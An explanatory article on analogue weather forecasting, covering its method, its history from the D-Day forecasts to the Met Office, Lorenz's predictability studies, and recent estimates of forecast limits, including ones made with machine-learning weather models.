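# Analogue forecasting: predicting weather and other geophysical fields from similar past states

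## What is an analogue forecast, and where did the idea come from?

Analogue forecasting predicts the weather by searching past records for a time when the atmosphere looked much as it does today and using what happened next as the forecast. Meteorologists did this by eye and from memory long before they had computers. Researchers have since applied the method to rain over the next few hours, river flow, avalanches, El Niño (the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather around the world) and the solar wind (the stream of charged particles that flows from the Sun). The method doesn't require knowledge of the laws that govern the system. A long record and a way of measuring similarity are always enough to produce a forecast, but the forecast may be poor.

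### The recipe

A *state* is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as the air pressure at each of a thousand points on a map. The *archive* is the collection of past states and a record of what followed each. An *analogue* is a past state that resembles the present one by a stated measure. Its *successor* is the state that followed it after the lead time, which is how far ahead the forecaster wants to predict.

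Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, give the recipe in its simplest form. Number the recorded states in order of time, so that x(1) is the oldest and x(M) is the present. Look through x(1) to x(M−1) for the state x(k) that lies closest to x(M). The forecast for T steps ahead is then the analogue's successor:

x(M+T) ≈ x(k+T)

They require that the distance between x(k) and x(M) not exceed a tolerance ε, and that x(k) not come from just before the present. Yesterday's weather usually resembles today's because both belong to the same spell, but it cannot be used for a two-day forecast because the weather two days after it has not happened yet.

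A system described by two numbers illustrates the arithmetic. Its present state is (1.0, 0.5), the archive holds four past states, and we want to forecast the first number one day ahead.

| Past state | Values | Distance from present state | First number a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| B | (−0.4, 1.1) | 1.52 | −0.9 |
| C | (1.6, 0.2) | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| D | (0.2, −0.8) | 1.53 | 0.6 |

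The straight-line distance to A is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. A is the nearest state, so the forecast is 0.4. To avoid relying on a single match, a forecaster could average what followed the two nearest states, A and C, which gives 0.85, more than twice as much. With such a small archive, the forecast depends heavily on how many matches the forecaster uses and how much weight each one gets.

State A is close to the present state but not equal to it, and the accuracy of the forecast depends on how small that gap is. In many systems, including the atmosphere, small differences grow roughly exponentially until the two states no longer resemble each other. Scientists call this *chaos*. Cecconi and colleagues write the growth as δ(T) ≈ δ(0)·e^(λT), where δ(0) is the initial gap, δ(T) is the gap after a time T, and λ is the growth rate, known as the Lyapunov exponent. If the forecaster can tolerate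 an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful for a time of about (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ(0)).

Because of the logarithm in that formula, halving the initial gap extends the forecast by only one doubling time. Suppose that differences in the toy system double every two days and that the forecaster can accept an error of 0.88. The gap of 0.22 then reaches the limit after two doublings, or four days. A match with half that gap, 0.11, gives a forecast that lasts six days. The formula holds strictly only while the gaps are very small, so these figures are an illustration. In systems without chaos the gap grows more slowly, and forecasts usually last longer.

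### What forecasters compare, and how they keep score

Most searches for large-scale weather analogues compare maps of *geopotential height*. These maps show the height at which air pressure falls to a fixed value, often 500 hectopascals, about half the pressure at sea level. *Long-Range Weather Forecasting* (Wada, 1975), a training text for forecasters, explains that forecasters prefer these maps because land masses affect them less than surface maps. The wind is strongest where the height contours are closest together, so one map gives a good picture of the flow over half the globe.

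The maps in a modern archive usually come from a *reanalysis*, in which a research centre feeds old observations into a single modern model of the atmosphere. The model fills the gaps between the observations in a consistent way. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis, for example, reaches back to 1871 and uses surface-pressure readings as its only atmospheric observations, according to Welker, Bieli and colleagues (2014), in *The D-Day landing of June 1944*.

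The main alternative to the analogue method is *numerical weather prediction*, in which a computer solves the physical equations of the atmosphere forward in time from today's conditions. Chaos also affects this approach, because nobody knows those conditions exactly. Forecasting centres therefore run their models many times from slightly different starting points to produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. An analogue forecaster can get an ensemble from the same search by keeping what followed each of several good matches. In the toy archive, 0.4 and 1.3 make an ensemble of two.

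Two baseline forecasts need almost no computation. *Persistence* predicts no change from now, and *climatology* predicts the usual value for the date. *Skill* is how much a forecast improves on a stated baseline. Suppose the first number in the toy system is 0.6 tomorrow. The analogue forecast of 0.4 was wrong by 0.2, while persistence, which would have predicted 1.0, was wrong by 0.4. The average of the four next-day values in the archive, used here in place of climatology, is 0.35, which was wrong by 0.25. One common way to express skill is one minus the ratio of the two errors, which gives the analogue forecast a skill of 0.5 against persistence but only 0.2 against climatology. In the mid-2000s the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, scored its monthly outlooks on a related scale, where perfect forecasts score 1 and constant forecasts of the long-term average score 0. The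 best scores at that range were around 0.6.

### Maps matched from memory, and the objection to it

Until the First World War, weather forecasting was largely analogue forecasting, though it wasn't called that. As Cecconi and colleagues recount, forecasters remembered similar patterns on past maps, roughly the boundaries between warm and cold air masses, and drew the next map accordingly. *Automated Long Range (Analog) Forecast Model*, a US Navy technical note by McConathy and Thormeyer (1974), describes experienced forecasters who still worked by "recall" from a mental catalogue of patterns. It also states the underlying assumption that if a past sequence of weather closely matches the current one, the same physical interactions are probably at work in both, even if nobody fully understands them.

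In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the common saying that the same causes always produce the same effects was of little use in a world "in which the same antecedents never again concur, and nothing ever happens twice". He thought physics works instead on the principle "that from like antecedents follow like consequents". Analogue forecasting depends entirely on that principle, and chaos limits how far ahead it works, because similar states soon develop into dissimilar ones.

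Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, made a similar argument against the forecasters of his day in the preface to *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). He held that solving the equations of motion and heat for the atmosphere would serve forecasting much better than consulting past maps. He was eventually proved right about the method, but his own attempt at such a calculation, done by hand during the First World War and reported in the same book, failed. Emanuel (2011) writes that it "failed rather spectacularly" in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, a memoir of the meteorologist who later studied analogues quantitatively. Until electronic computers arrived, forecasters had little choice but to keep relying on precedent.

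Forecasters who wanted to predict the weather weeks or months ahead tried to use past cases more systematically. Wada names the main figures in a historical review. In the Soviet Union, Multanovsky (1933) divided the year into "natural synoptic periods", during each of which storms and areas of high pressure follow set tracks. In Germany, Baur (1936) introduced the *Grosswetterlage*, the average pressure pattern over a large region while the character of the circulation stays the same. Both men and their followers compiled catalogues of weather types for practical forecasting. In the United States, forecasters used a weather-typing method for military operations during the Second World War, and Namias (1953) reviewed ten years of experiments with 30-day forecasts.

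A weather type is a coarse kind of analogue. The forecaster assigns today's map to a category, and every past map in that category counts as a match. In 1971, Wada and Kitahara published a scheme that divided the Northern Hemisphere into four quadrants and classified the westerly winds in each as stronger or weaker than normal, giving sixteen possible types. Maps with three or more strong quadrants went into class Z, those with three or more weak ones into class M, and those with two of each into class S. They sorted the monthly and five-day average maps of 1946 to 1970 this way.

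The scheme is objective and quick to apply, but two maps of the same type can still differ a great deal, which a measured distance between them would show. Wada wrote that the scheme might help long-range forecasts if the sequence of types turned out to have some regularity.

### Krick's forecast for D-Day

The best-known analogue forecast, and the most disputed, was made for the invasion of Normandy. The Allies needed a day of moderate wind and broken cloud, and the tides and the moon allowed only 5, 6, 19 or 20 June 1944. Six forecasters worked at three centres linked by telephone. Irving Krick and Ben Holzman forecast for the US air forces, Sverre Petterssen and C. K. M. Douglas for the Met Office, and two naval officers for the Royal Navy. James Stagg, a British meteorologist, chaired the discussions and briefed General Eisenhower. The American pair relied heavily on analogues. According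 to HuffPost's *The Forecast for D-Day and the Weatherman Behind Ike's Greatest Gamble*, they compared the day's observations with 40 years of daily maps and expected the weather that had followed the closest match. Their British colleagues had a low opinion of this method.

Lawrence Hogben, one of the two naval forecasters, later described how the teams voted. On the evening of Saturday 3 June, the Americans favoured landing on Monday the 5th, and the other two teams opposed it. Overnight, observations showed a stormy front approaching the Channel. The Americans gave in, and Eisenhower postponed the landing. On Sunday evening, the Americans and the Royal Navy favoured landing on Tuesday, while the Met Office hesitated. The landing went ahead on the 6th in barely tolerable conditions.

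Krick claimed the credit for the rest of his life. In a popular book of 1954 he wrote that the British, using short-range methods, "could see no weather coming up" that would justify the risk, whereas the Americans, using analogues, saw "possible" weather. In 1984 he still maintained that the invasion could have succeeded on 5 June. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *He Keeps Predicting, Come Hail, High Water* reported that Krick, then 78, also claimed to be the only meteorologist who could make reliable forecasts years in advance.

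The historian James Fleming contrasts this version with Petterssen's in *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day* (2004). Petterssen pointed out that Krick never mentioned the British forecast that had led to the postponement, and that following the American forecast for the 5th would have ended in disaster. When Krick defended the 5th in 1984, another meteorologist reminded him that Channel winds had reached force six to seven that day, and that force four was enough to swamp landing craft.

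Later assessments of Krick are slightly more favourable than Petterssen's. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Persson reviewed transcripts of the forecasters' telephone discussions and concluded that the analogue method performed worse than its adherents claimed but better than its critics alleged. The American Meteorological Society, in its summary of his research, credits the analogue system with spotting a change in the large-scale flow from a mainly west-to-east pattern to a more meandering one. That change produced the lull, but the ridge of high pressure that the Allied forecasters had expected on the 6th never arrived. The lull came from a departing storm that lingered.

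A modern reconstruction suggests that the American error about the 5th was easy to make. *D-Day Analyses* (2014), by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ran a recent forecasting model on the surviving observations. A forecast for midday on 5 June started 60 hours earlier would have supported postponement, but one started 84 hours earlier gave a much weaker storm and calmer conditions in the Channel. The test somewhat overstates the model's skill, because the starting conditions drew on observations from several hours after the nominal start.

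We can learn little about analogues from this episode alone. In Hogben's account, the Americans voted "go" on both days, and a forecaster who always said "go" would have had the same record of one miss and one hit. The matches themselves are more instructive. Welker and colleagues write that Krick's team consistently found analogues that pointed to acceptable weather on 5 June. Hogben recalled that the forecasters could find no analogue in their records for a situation that the Americans afterwards called unique in the annals of June weather. Both statements can be true, because a search for the closest past map always finds one, even if the resemblance is poor. Good precedents for June 1944 were scarce. By Welker and colleagues' count, it ranked seventh for storm frequency over Britain among the 138 Junes from 1871 to 2008, and Krick had only 40 years to search.

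Hogben drew a different lesson, about committees. He thought the Americans alone might have sent the fleet into the storm of the 5th, and the Met Office alone might have rejected the 6th as well and waited for the 19th. On the 17th all three teams forecast calm weather for the 19th, but a gale arrived and destroyed one of the two artificial harbours.

### The Met Office's monthly forecasts

Despite earlier British scorn for Krick's method, the Met Office based its monthly forecasts on analogues in the 1960s. It had begun issuing them regularly in 1963, after an exceptionally severe winter. Murphy (2022), who worked there, recalls in *Ensembles and probabilities in the 1980s* that the Met Office published the forecasts until 1980 and then supplied them to commercial customers.

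The Spectator magazine mocked an early forecast, for December 1963, as "cagey". The Met Office replied in a letter, printed there as *Fair Weather Forecast*, that listed the definite predictions in the forecast's eighty words. Rainfall would be below average in the south-east and near average elsewhere. Temperatures would be below average in England and Wales and about average in Scotland, with some severe cold spells and freezing fog but little snow. The Met Office added that forecasters had to choose phrases they could check against the weather afterwards.

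The results of that checking reached Parliament in April 1967. According to Hansard (1967), the official record of debates, the minister Merlyn Rees explained that the forecasts were based on analogies with the weather patterns of earlier years, and that about three quarters of them were in "moderate or good agreement" with what happened. He said some had to fail because a close match cannot always be found in the past. A member had asked about the long spell of westerly winds that had just ended. The forecast issued at the end of February had indicated that the winds would persist, but the one from the middle of the month had given no hint of this.

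The three-quarters figure is hard to judge without a baseline. A forecaster who wrote "near average" every month would also have been in moderate agreement with the weather much of the time, but Parliament was not told how often. According to Murphy's later summary, forecasts expressed as probabilities had modest skill on average, with less in the 1970s than in the 1980s. By the 1980s the forecasters' main technique was now a statistical method that predicted the probability of six typical pressure patterns. Analogues still helped turn the predicted pressure pattern into temperature and rainfall forecasts.

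The US Navy published a comparison with baselines for a computerised analogue model that had 28 years of maps. The first version, which ran from March 1969 to July 1970, used the single best match from the archive. The correlation between that match and the current map averaged only 0.70 to 0.75 (1 is perfect), and McConathy and Thormeyer report that the forecasts beat persistence and climatology only occasionally. A version that averaged ten matches did better. Over four years it beat persistence from the third day onwards and beat climatology out to six or seven days, later eight or more. The Navy did not distribute forecasts beyond 10 to 12 days because they had no skill. These results show how quickly a match lost its value for predicting daily maps, but they don't show that the Met Office's forecasts failed, because a month's average weather is a different target.

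### Lorenz tests statistics against equations

In the 1950s Edward Lorenz, who had trained as a mathematician and become a meteorologist during the war, took over a project on statistical forecasting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Numerical weather prediction was still new. Emanuel writes that some statistical forecasters had come to believe that linear regression would do at least as well as the physical equations ever could, and that a theorem by the mathematician Norbert Wiener supported them. Linear regression predicts each future value as a weighted sum of present values, with weights that fit the past record as closely as possible.

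Lorenz doubted the claim and designed a test. He would have a computer run a small set of equations forward to produce an artificial weather record, then see how well regression could reproduce it. Since he knew the equations exactly, any shortfall would come from the regression. He saw from the start that the artificial weather must not repeat itself, because a periodic record contains a perfect match for every state and is trivial to predict from its own past. He eventually settled on twelve equations, a simplified description of a rotating fluid with layers of different density, whose solutions never repeated. Regression gave mediocre forecasts of them. The result counted against linear formulas, but an analogue search is not a linear formula, so how well one would do remained an open question.

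Lorenz became famous for a discovery he made with the same twelve equations. In 1961, to examine one stretch of the record more closely, he typed in a row of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the machine. The new run followed the old one at first, then diverged until the two were as different as two randomly chosen states. The printout had given three decimal places, while the computer kept six. In effect, Lorenz had started from a near-perfect analogue, off by less than one part in a thousand, and watched it diverge from the original. If the atmosphere behaved the same way, detailed forecasts far ahead would be impossible, and the rate of divergence would determine how far ahead forecasters could predict. In 1969 he tried to measure that rate in real weather maps, using pairs of days that resembled each other.

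## What did Lorenz find when he searched for analogues in 1969?

Lorenz searched for analogues to measure how predictable the atmosphere is, not to issue forecasts. If the weather map for a day in January 1965 closely resembles one from January 1963, we can treat the 1965 map as the 1963 map plus an error, much like the error in a forecasting centre's observations of today's weather. The rate at which the weather in the two years then diverges shows how fast the atmosphere amplifies an error of that size.

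Other researchers in the 1960s measured the same growth by running a computer model twice from slightly different starting points. Some meteorologists suspected that the results reflected the model more than the atmosphere, as Dockery (1972) recounts in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, a master's thesis that Lorenz supervised at MIT. The models of the time calculated only large-scale motions and represented thunderstorms and gusts crudely, if at all. Real weather maps include the effects of motion at every scale.

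### Five years of maps, compared in pairs

Lorenz used twice-daily heights of the 200, 500 and 850 hectopascal surfaces for 1963 to 1967, at 1,003 points over the Northern Hemisphere. These surfaces lie very roughly 12, 5.5 and 1.5 kilometres above sea level. He compared each state with states from other years within a month of the same calendar date. Using different years excluded pairs from a single spell of weather, and staying within a month kept the season roughly the same. The search covered more than 400,000 pairs.

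Ideally, two analogues would also match in wind, temperature, moisture, cloud, snow cover and sea surface temperature. Lorenz used heights because they were convenient, and at the scale of his grid they largely determine the wind and temperature. He measured the difference between two states as the root-mean-square height difference, which is the square root of the average squared difference across the grid points. He weighted the result because heights vary more in some seasons than in others.

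E is the difference between two maps divided by the average difference for the whole sample. It is 0 for identical maps and about 1 for two maps picked at random. A growing error also levels off at about 1, because by then the two states have only the season in common.

Lorenz found many mediocre analogues and no good ones. Even the closest pair differed by more than half the average difference. Most pairs differed by almost the same amount, with a standard deviation only about 10% of the average, based on the spread that Dockery quotes. From this distribution, Lorenz estimated that he would need 140 years of maps to find a pair that differed by half the average, because a hemisphere's weather can vary in so many independent ways.

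The gap between the closest pairs grew by nearly 10% a day, a rate at which it would double in about eight days. None of the gaps could actually have doubled, because they started above half the ceiling. This growth rate applies only to errors far larger than those in a modern analysis of the day's weather.

### The quadratic hypothesis

To estimate how fast small errors grow, Lorenz had to extrapolate. He assumed that the average error obeys the equation

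dE/dt = aE − bE²

The first term makes small errors grow exponentially at the rate a, and the second slows the growth as the error gets larger. Lorenz chose a squared term because the atmosphere's equations are nonlinear mainly because of *advection*, the transport of heat and momentum by the wind. Advection multiplies one changing quantity by another, so the equations for the error also contain products of two errors.

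Since growth stops at E = 1, a and b must be equal, and the equation becomes dE/dt = aE(1 − E). Its solution is

E/(1 − E) = C·e^(at)

where C depends on the starting error. E itself grows ever more slowly, but the ratio E/(1 − E) doubles at a constant interval of (ln 2)/a. For a very small error the ratio is almost the same as E, so this interval is the doubling time of small errors. Lorenz could therefore estimate it from large errors, provided that the equation held at every size.

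He did this by comparing the gap on one day with the gap on the next. He left out the day of the match itself, because a random error is a mixture of patterns, some growing and others dying away, and at first they tend to cancel. After a day or so the growing patterns dominate. Plotted against each other, the two gaps fell close to a straight line:

E(next day) = 0.78 × E(today) + 0.22

For a pair at 0.9 of the ceiling, the line gives 0.922 a day later. The ratio E/(1 − E) therefore rises from 9 to 11.8, a 31% increase that corresponds to a doubling time of 2.5 days. Lorenz's best estimate for small errors was also 2.5 days. The same line gives 2.3 days for a pair at 0.8 and 2.8 days at the ceiling, so the result depends somewhat on the starting point.

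The equation also explains why small errors double in 2.5 days while large ones can take eight days to double. The growth rate at any size is a(1 − E), so the doubling time at that rate is 2.5/(1 − E) days. At 0.7 of the ceiling this gives 8.3 days, close to what Lorenz measured for his closest pairs.

| Error as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate per day | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
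| Close to 0 | 28% | 2.5 days |
| 0.25 | 21% | 3.3 days |
| 0.5 | 14% | 5.0 days |
| 0.7 | 8% | 8.3 days |
| 0.9 | 3% | 25 days |

All of Lorenz's evidence came from the lower part of this table, so the figures for errors below half the ceiling depend entirely on the equation.

### Where the two-week limit came from

The two-week limit on forecasting daily weather, which many accounts credit to Lorenz, is older than his analogue study. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, trace it to a 1966 report by a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney. The panel used three models of the global circulation, settled on an error-doubling time of five days, and put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

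The models did not agree closely on how quickly errors grew. In one set of runs, the forecasts lost all skill in the Northern Hemisphere after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial error. In another model, errors grew slowly for the first month, while the flow was nearly periodic, and doubled in six or seven days only after the flow became irregular.

Lorenz's doubling time was half the panel's, yet it leads to a similar limit. An error that doubles every five days without slowing grows about sevenfold in two weeks, from a seventh of the ceiling to the ceiling. Under the quadratic equation with a 2.5-day doubling time, an error that starts at a seventh of the ceiling takes 13 days to reach six sevenths. In the same period, Lorenz suggested a limit of "perhaps three weeks" and was reluctant to name a maximum without a safety factor.

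Joseph Smagorinsky, who had built one of the panel's models, objected to the extrapolation. He argued that the record was too short to contain close analogues, and that Lorenz had obtained a doubling time below three days only by applying the quadratic hypothesis to large errors. The criticism of the evidence was fair, since Lorenz had no pair with an error below half the ceiling. But Smagorinsky's newer model, which had nine levels and included moisture, gave a doubling time of three days for the smallest errors. He concluded that forecasts of large-scale weather had a limit of "at least 3 weeks". By 1969 he and Lorenz were close on both the growth rate and the limit, and they differed mainly over whether either could be estimated from weather maps.

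### The same search in a rotating tank

Nobody could obtain 140 years of upper-air maps, so Dockery tried a fluid that produces its "weather" faster. The *dish-pan* was a cylinder of water one metre in radius and 10 centimetres deep on a turntable. Its rim was heated to represent the tropics, and its centre was cooled to represent the pole. With the right heating and rotation, a wavy jet much like the jet stream forms around the centre and never quite repeats itself. One revolution counts as a day, so at two minutes per revolution the tank could in principle produce a year of maps in about 12 hours.

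The water in the tank follows equations of the same form as the atmosphere's, so its small motions affect its large ones. The tank has no clouds or mountains, and the effect of rotation does not change across it as it does with latitude on Earth.

Allan Faller and his staff ran the experiments at the University of Maryland. The first lasted almost 51 hours, but the flow kept changing character and a layer of dust eventually formed on the surface. In the second run, a glass cover kept the dust out but also stopped evaporation from cooling the surface, and the jet became almost perfectly circular. Faster rotation restored the waves, but by then the camera's film had begun to jam and the pictures overlapped.

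Dockery got about a hundred usable photographs from the first run. He measured an average of 163 velocities per photograph from the streaks left by floating tracers, with an error of about 20%. Because the tank is round, he also tried rotating one photograph against another to find better matches. This improved many average matches but made some of the good ones worse, and he gave it up.

The two states in the tank's best match differed by slightly less than half the average difference, so the match was little better than the best one in the atmosphere. In the closest group that Lorenz could follow reliably, the gap averaged 0.65 of the ceiling and grew by 11% per revolution, which implies a doubling time of 6.6 "days". Under the quadratic hypothesis, the doubling time for small errors was 1.7 "days", with a 95% range of 1.2 to 2.8.

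Dockery concluded that small errors in the atmosphere probably double in two to three days. That range includes Lorenz's estimate of 2.5 days but not Charney's of five. But Dockery used the same extrapolation as Lorenz, so his estimate could not test whether the quadratic equation was right. It showed only that large errors in a similar fluid behave similarly.

### Lorenz makes his own analogues

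By the mid-1970s, large circulation models generally gave error-doubling times of two to four days. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), Lorenz explained why more accurate observations of the large-scale flow would not extend forecasts indefinitely. Errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors in the larger scales of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, which then double every three days as if they had been present from the start. He inferred "an absolute limit of a few weeks" for forecasting day-to-day weather.

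Seven years later, Lorenz found a way to test the quadratic equation on smaller errors. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, used the daily forecasts that ECMWF had issued over 100 days from 1 December 1980. The centre's analysis of today's weather and the forecast for today that it made yesterday describe two slightly different states of the atmosphere, and the model has already run forward from both. Comparing the one-day and two-day forecasts for tomorrow shows how much the difference has grown. Lorenz could therefore treat each pair of forecasts as a pair of close analogues, without any new computer runs.

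The smallest gap was 25 metres in the height of the 500 hectopascal surface, less than a quarter of the ceiling of about 110 metres. No pair in the 1969 search had been nearly that close. The 25-metre gap took about 3.5 days to double, and larger gaps grew more slowly. Lorenz plotted the growth in each one-day step against the size of the gap. If the quadratic equation was right, the points would lie on a parabola, and he judged that they came remarkably close to one.

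The best-fitting parabola gave a doubling time of 2.40 days for very small errors. With that value, the equation predicts that a gap of 25 metres doubles in 3.6 days, close to the measured 3.5. Some agreement is to be expected, because Lorenz fitted the curve to the same forecasts. He warned that other curves would fit about as well.

He repeated the calculation after correcting the average and variability of the model's forecasts, and the doubling time fell to 2.16 days. For the Northern Hemisphere alone it fell to 1.85 days, which he attributed to winter, when the hemisphere's weather is most active. He had foreseen that more realistic models might give shorter doubling times, which would leave less room to improve forecasts.

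Forecast errors grew faster than the differences between forecasts. Faults in the model caused the extra growth, and Lorenz used it to estimate how much a better model could improve forecasts. Even with no improvement in the one-day forecast, ten-day forecasts might become as good as the seven-day forecasts of 1981, and 13.5-day forecasts as good as that year's ten-day forecasts. Halving the one-day error would add another two days. He concluded that forecasts better than guesswork were possible "nearly two weeks in advance", but that predicting the weather on a particular day a month ahead still seemed out of the question.

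Lorenz listed several reasons for caution. He had looked at one pressure level in one winter, and his results might not apply to tropical cloud and rain. The differences between forecasts probably resembled forecast errors more closely than observation errors. They also showed how fast the model's solutions diverged rather than how fast states of the real atmosphere did, a weakness that natural analogues had avoided. The 1969 estimate from real weather and the 1982 estimate from a model had different flaws, so their agreement on about 2.5 days is stronger evidence than either estimate alone.

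### Do close pairs really diverge faster?

The quadratic equation assumes that closer pairs diverge faster because their gap is smaller. But close pairs may also involve different kinds of weather than poorly matched pairs, since ordinary weather recurs more often than extreme weather and has more close matches. In 1969 Lorenz considered whether his smallest errors happened to occur in states where errors grow fastest, and he rejected the idea. Researchers have only recently tested the question with a record long enough to contain many good matches.

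Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026), in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, applied Lorenz's method to air in a wind tunnel at Modane, France. A probe had measured wind speed at one point 25,000 times a second for 1,000 seconds. They defined a state as three successive readings, or 10 or 15 in other tests. For each state in a later stretch of the record, they searched the first 419 seconds for its 50 nearest matches, or 200 for the longer states. Close analogues were plentiful because each state contained so few numbers to match.

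The closest matches diverged fastest, as Lorenz had supposed. The gaps between matches grew exponentially at first, then more slowly, following a power law, and levelled off once the matches no longer resembled each other. But the initial exponential rate fell steadily as the starting gap widened, even for gaps far below that final level, where the quadratic equation predicts nearly equal rates.

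Granero Belinchon and colleagues attribute this to a sampling bias. Rare, violent gusts have few close matches, so they make up a larger share of the poorly matched group, and errors in that group apparently grow more slowly. They could not confirm this explanation with their data and suggested testing it in simulations. If a similar bias affected Lorenz's maps, part of the slowdown that he attributed to the size of the error came from the kinds of weather in each group. However, the experiment used wind speed at one point, while Lorenz compared hemispheric maps, so it cannot show how large the effect would be in the weather.

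### Large-scale waves and blocking

A single doubling time for the whole hemisphere does not show differences between large and small features. In *System Predictability Assessed by Low Wavenumber Fourier Components and Analogue Pair Progression*, Liddle, Moosmüller and Lewis (2023) asked whether the largest features stay predictable for longer. They were interested in *Rex blocks*, persistent ridges of high pressure that can keep winter storms away from the western United States.

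They compared every winter day from 1979–80 to 2016–17 with every day of the other winters, a total of 5,694,300 comparisons, using the same three pressure levels as Lorenz. The smallest difference was 72.7 metres, or 0.47 of their ceiling of 155.2 metres. They had compared about 14 times as many pairs as Lorenz did in 1969, but their best match was only slightly closer than his. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later search covered only winter and used no seasonal weighting. One of the most similar pairs was 23 January 2014 and 9 December 1986, when a strong ridge stood over the eastern Pacific on both days. The maps from three days before and three days after those dates were only vaguely similar.

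Because very close pairs were scarce, Liddle and colleagues kept all 22,287 pairs that differed by 100 metres or less. They then removed those whose following 21 days ran past the end of February, which left 8,502. They split the height field along each circle of latitude into waves, each with a wavenumber equal to its number of crests around the globe, so a low number means a broad wave. For each wave, they tracked the difference in position and strength between the two members of a pair and counted the days until the average difference reached the level expected of unrelated days.

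| Wavenumber | Position, 40°N | Strength, 40°N | Position, 20–80°N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 days | over 21 | 16 |
| 3 | over 21 | over 21 | 14 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | over 21 | 3 | 19 |
| 6 | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

As expected, the broadest waves generally stayed alike for longest, but not always. Wave 5 kept its position for over 21 days at 40°N but its strength for only three. Wave 4, though broader, kept its position there for only nine days and its strength for seven. The test also counts any average resemblance better than chance as predictability, even if too weak for a useful forecast. The results support a longer predictability limit for the position of very large waves, but are weaker evidence for Liddle and colleagues' further suggestion that forecasts could reach into the seasonal range.

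### Estimates of the limit in 2025 and 2026

Modern models have moved the estimates modestly beyond two weeks, as Vonich and Hakim (2025) summarise in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. One study found that cutting the errors in starting conditions to a tenth of their current size would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In pairs of runs with models fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts, which smooths out the unpredictable detail, extends skill to about 23 days.

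Vonich and Hakim obtained a much longer figure with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2015. Working in hindsight, they ran the model forward from the reanalysis for a date in 2020, compared the result with what had happened, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times. The error at ten days fell by an average of 86%, and every case improved. In a subset of 61 cases that they adjusted against 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and remained useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days.

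Lorenz measured how quickly two similar states separate, whereas Vonich and Hakim looked for a starting state from which the model could follow the real weather. Finding that state required knowledge of the following month's weather, so no forecaster could have used it at the time. GraphCast also ran on a one-degree grid, about 110 kilometres at the equator, which is too coarse to represent the small motions that Lorenz thought caused the limit.

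The adjusted starting states may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim used them to start Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model, the improvement was much smaller, peaking at 21% on day four. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they also tested small corrections to GraphCast's internal weights, with the starting state unchanged. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so they could not tell from a better forecast alone whether the starting state or the model had been at fault.

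To separate the two, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and otherwise changed only GraphCast's weights. The gap between the two models' improvements then shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the earlier starting states had partly compensated for GraphCast's errors. The 33-day result therefore shows how long a tuned GraphCast forecast can follow weather that has already happened, but not how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted.

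## How long an archive does a good match need?

In 1969 Lorenz estimated that 140 years of maps would contain one pair that differed by only half as much as the average pair. A forecaster needs a match for today's map in particular, and it has to be close enough that the weather following it stays similar for several days. *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?* (Van den Dool, 1994) derives a relation between the length of the archive, the distance from an arbitrary state to its nearest match, and the number of independent ways in which the field varies. Finding two flows that agree to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere would take an archive of about 10^30 years.

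### Effective degrees of freedom

Lorenz described each pressure surface by 1,003 heights, but those heights do not vary independently. A ridge of high pressure covers many neighbouring points, so when the height at one point is unusually high, the heights at the others usually are too. A field's *effective degrees of freedom* are the number of independent ways it varies.

In *Empirical Methods in Short-Term Climate Prediction*, Van den Dool treats the atmosphere's variation as N equal, independent parts. He takes into account how much of the total variation each independent pattern in a data set represents, because a plain count of the patterns would rise without limit as observations became denser and small imperfections added patterns of their own. Today's weather is then a point in N-dimensional space, with the usual weather for the date at the centre. Over the years the point varies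 equally in every direction.

Researchers can also use the same number to estimate how many stations a network needs to represent a field, according to *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999), and to compare simulated fields with observed ones.

The distances between unrelated maps give one estimate of N, the number of independent directions. These distances vary widely when N is small, because a chance agreement in one direction has a large effect. As N grows, the chance effects average out, and the relative spread of the distances falls as about 1/√(2N). Lorenz's distances had a spread of about 10%, which implies about 50 directions for his three pressure surfaces together. Other methods give roughly 20 for the Northern Hemisphere's sea-level pressure alone. Even the lower estimate leaves almost no hope of a close match.

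### The chance of a match

Suppose a past state must match today's to within a tenth of a standard deviation in every independent direction, which is roughly the accuracy of the observations. Van den Dool puts the observational error in the 500 hectopascal height below 10 metres. Unrelated maps at that level differ by about 110 metres, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 80 metres.

If the values in each direction follow a bell curve, so does the difference between two unrelated states, with a standard deviation √2 times as large. The chance that two states differ by less than a tenth of the original standard deviation in one direction is 0.056, or about 1 in 18. If the directions are independent, these chances multiply, so the states match in two directions about once in 315 cases, and in twenty directions about once in 10^25.

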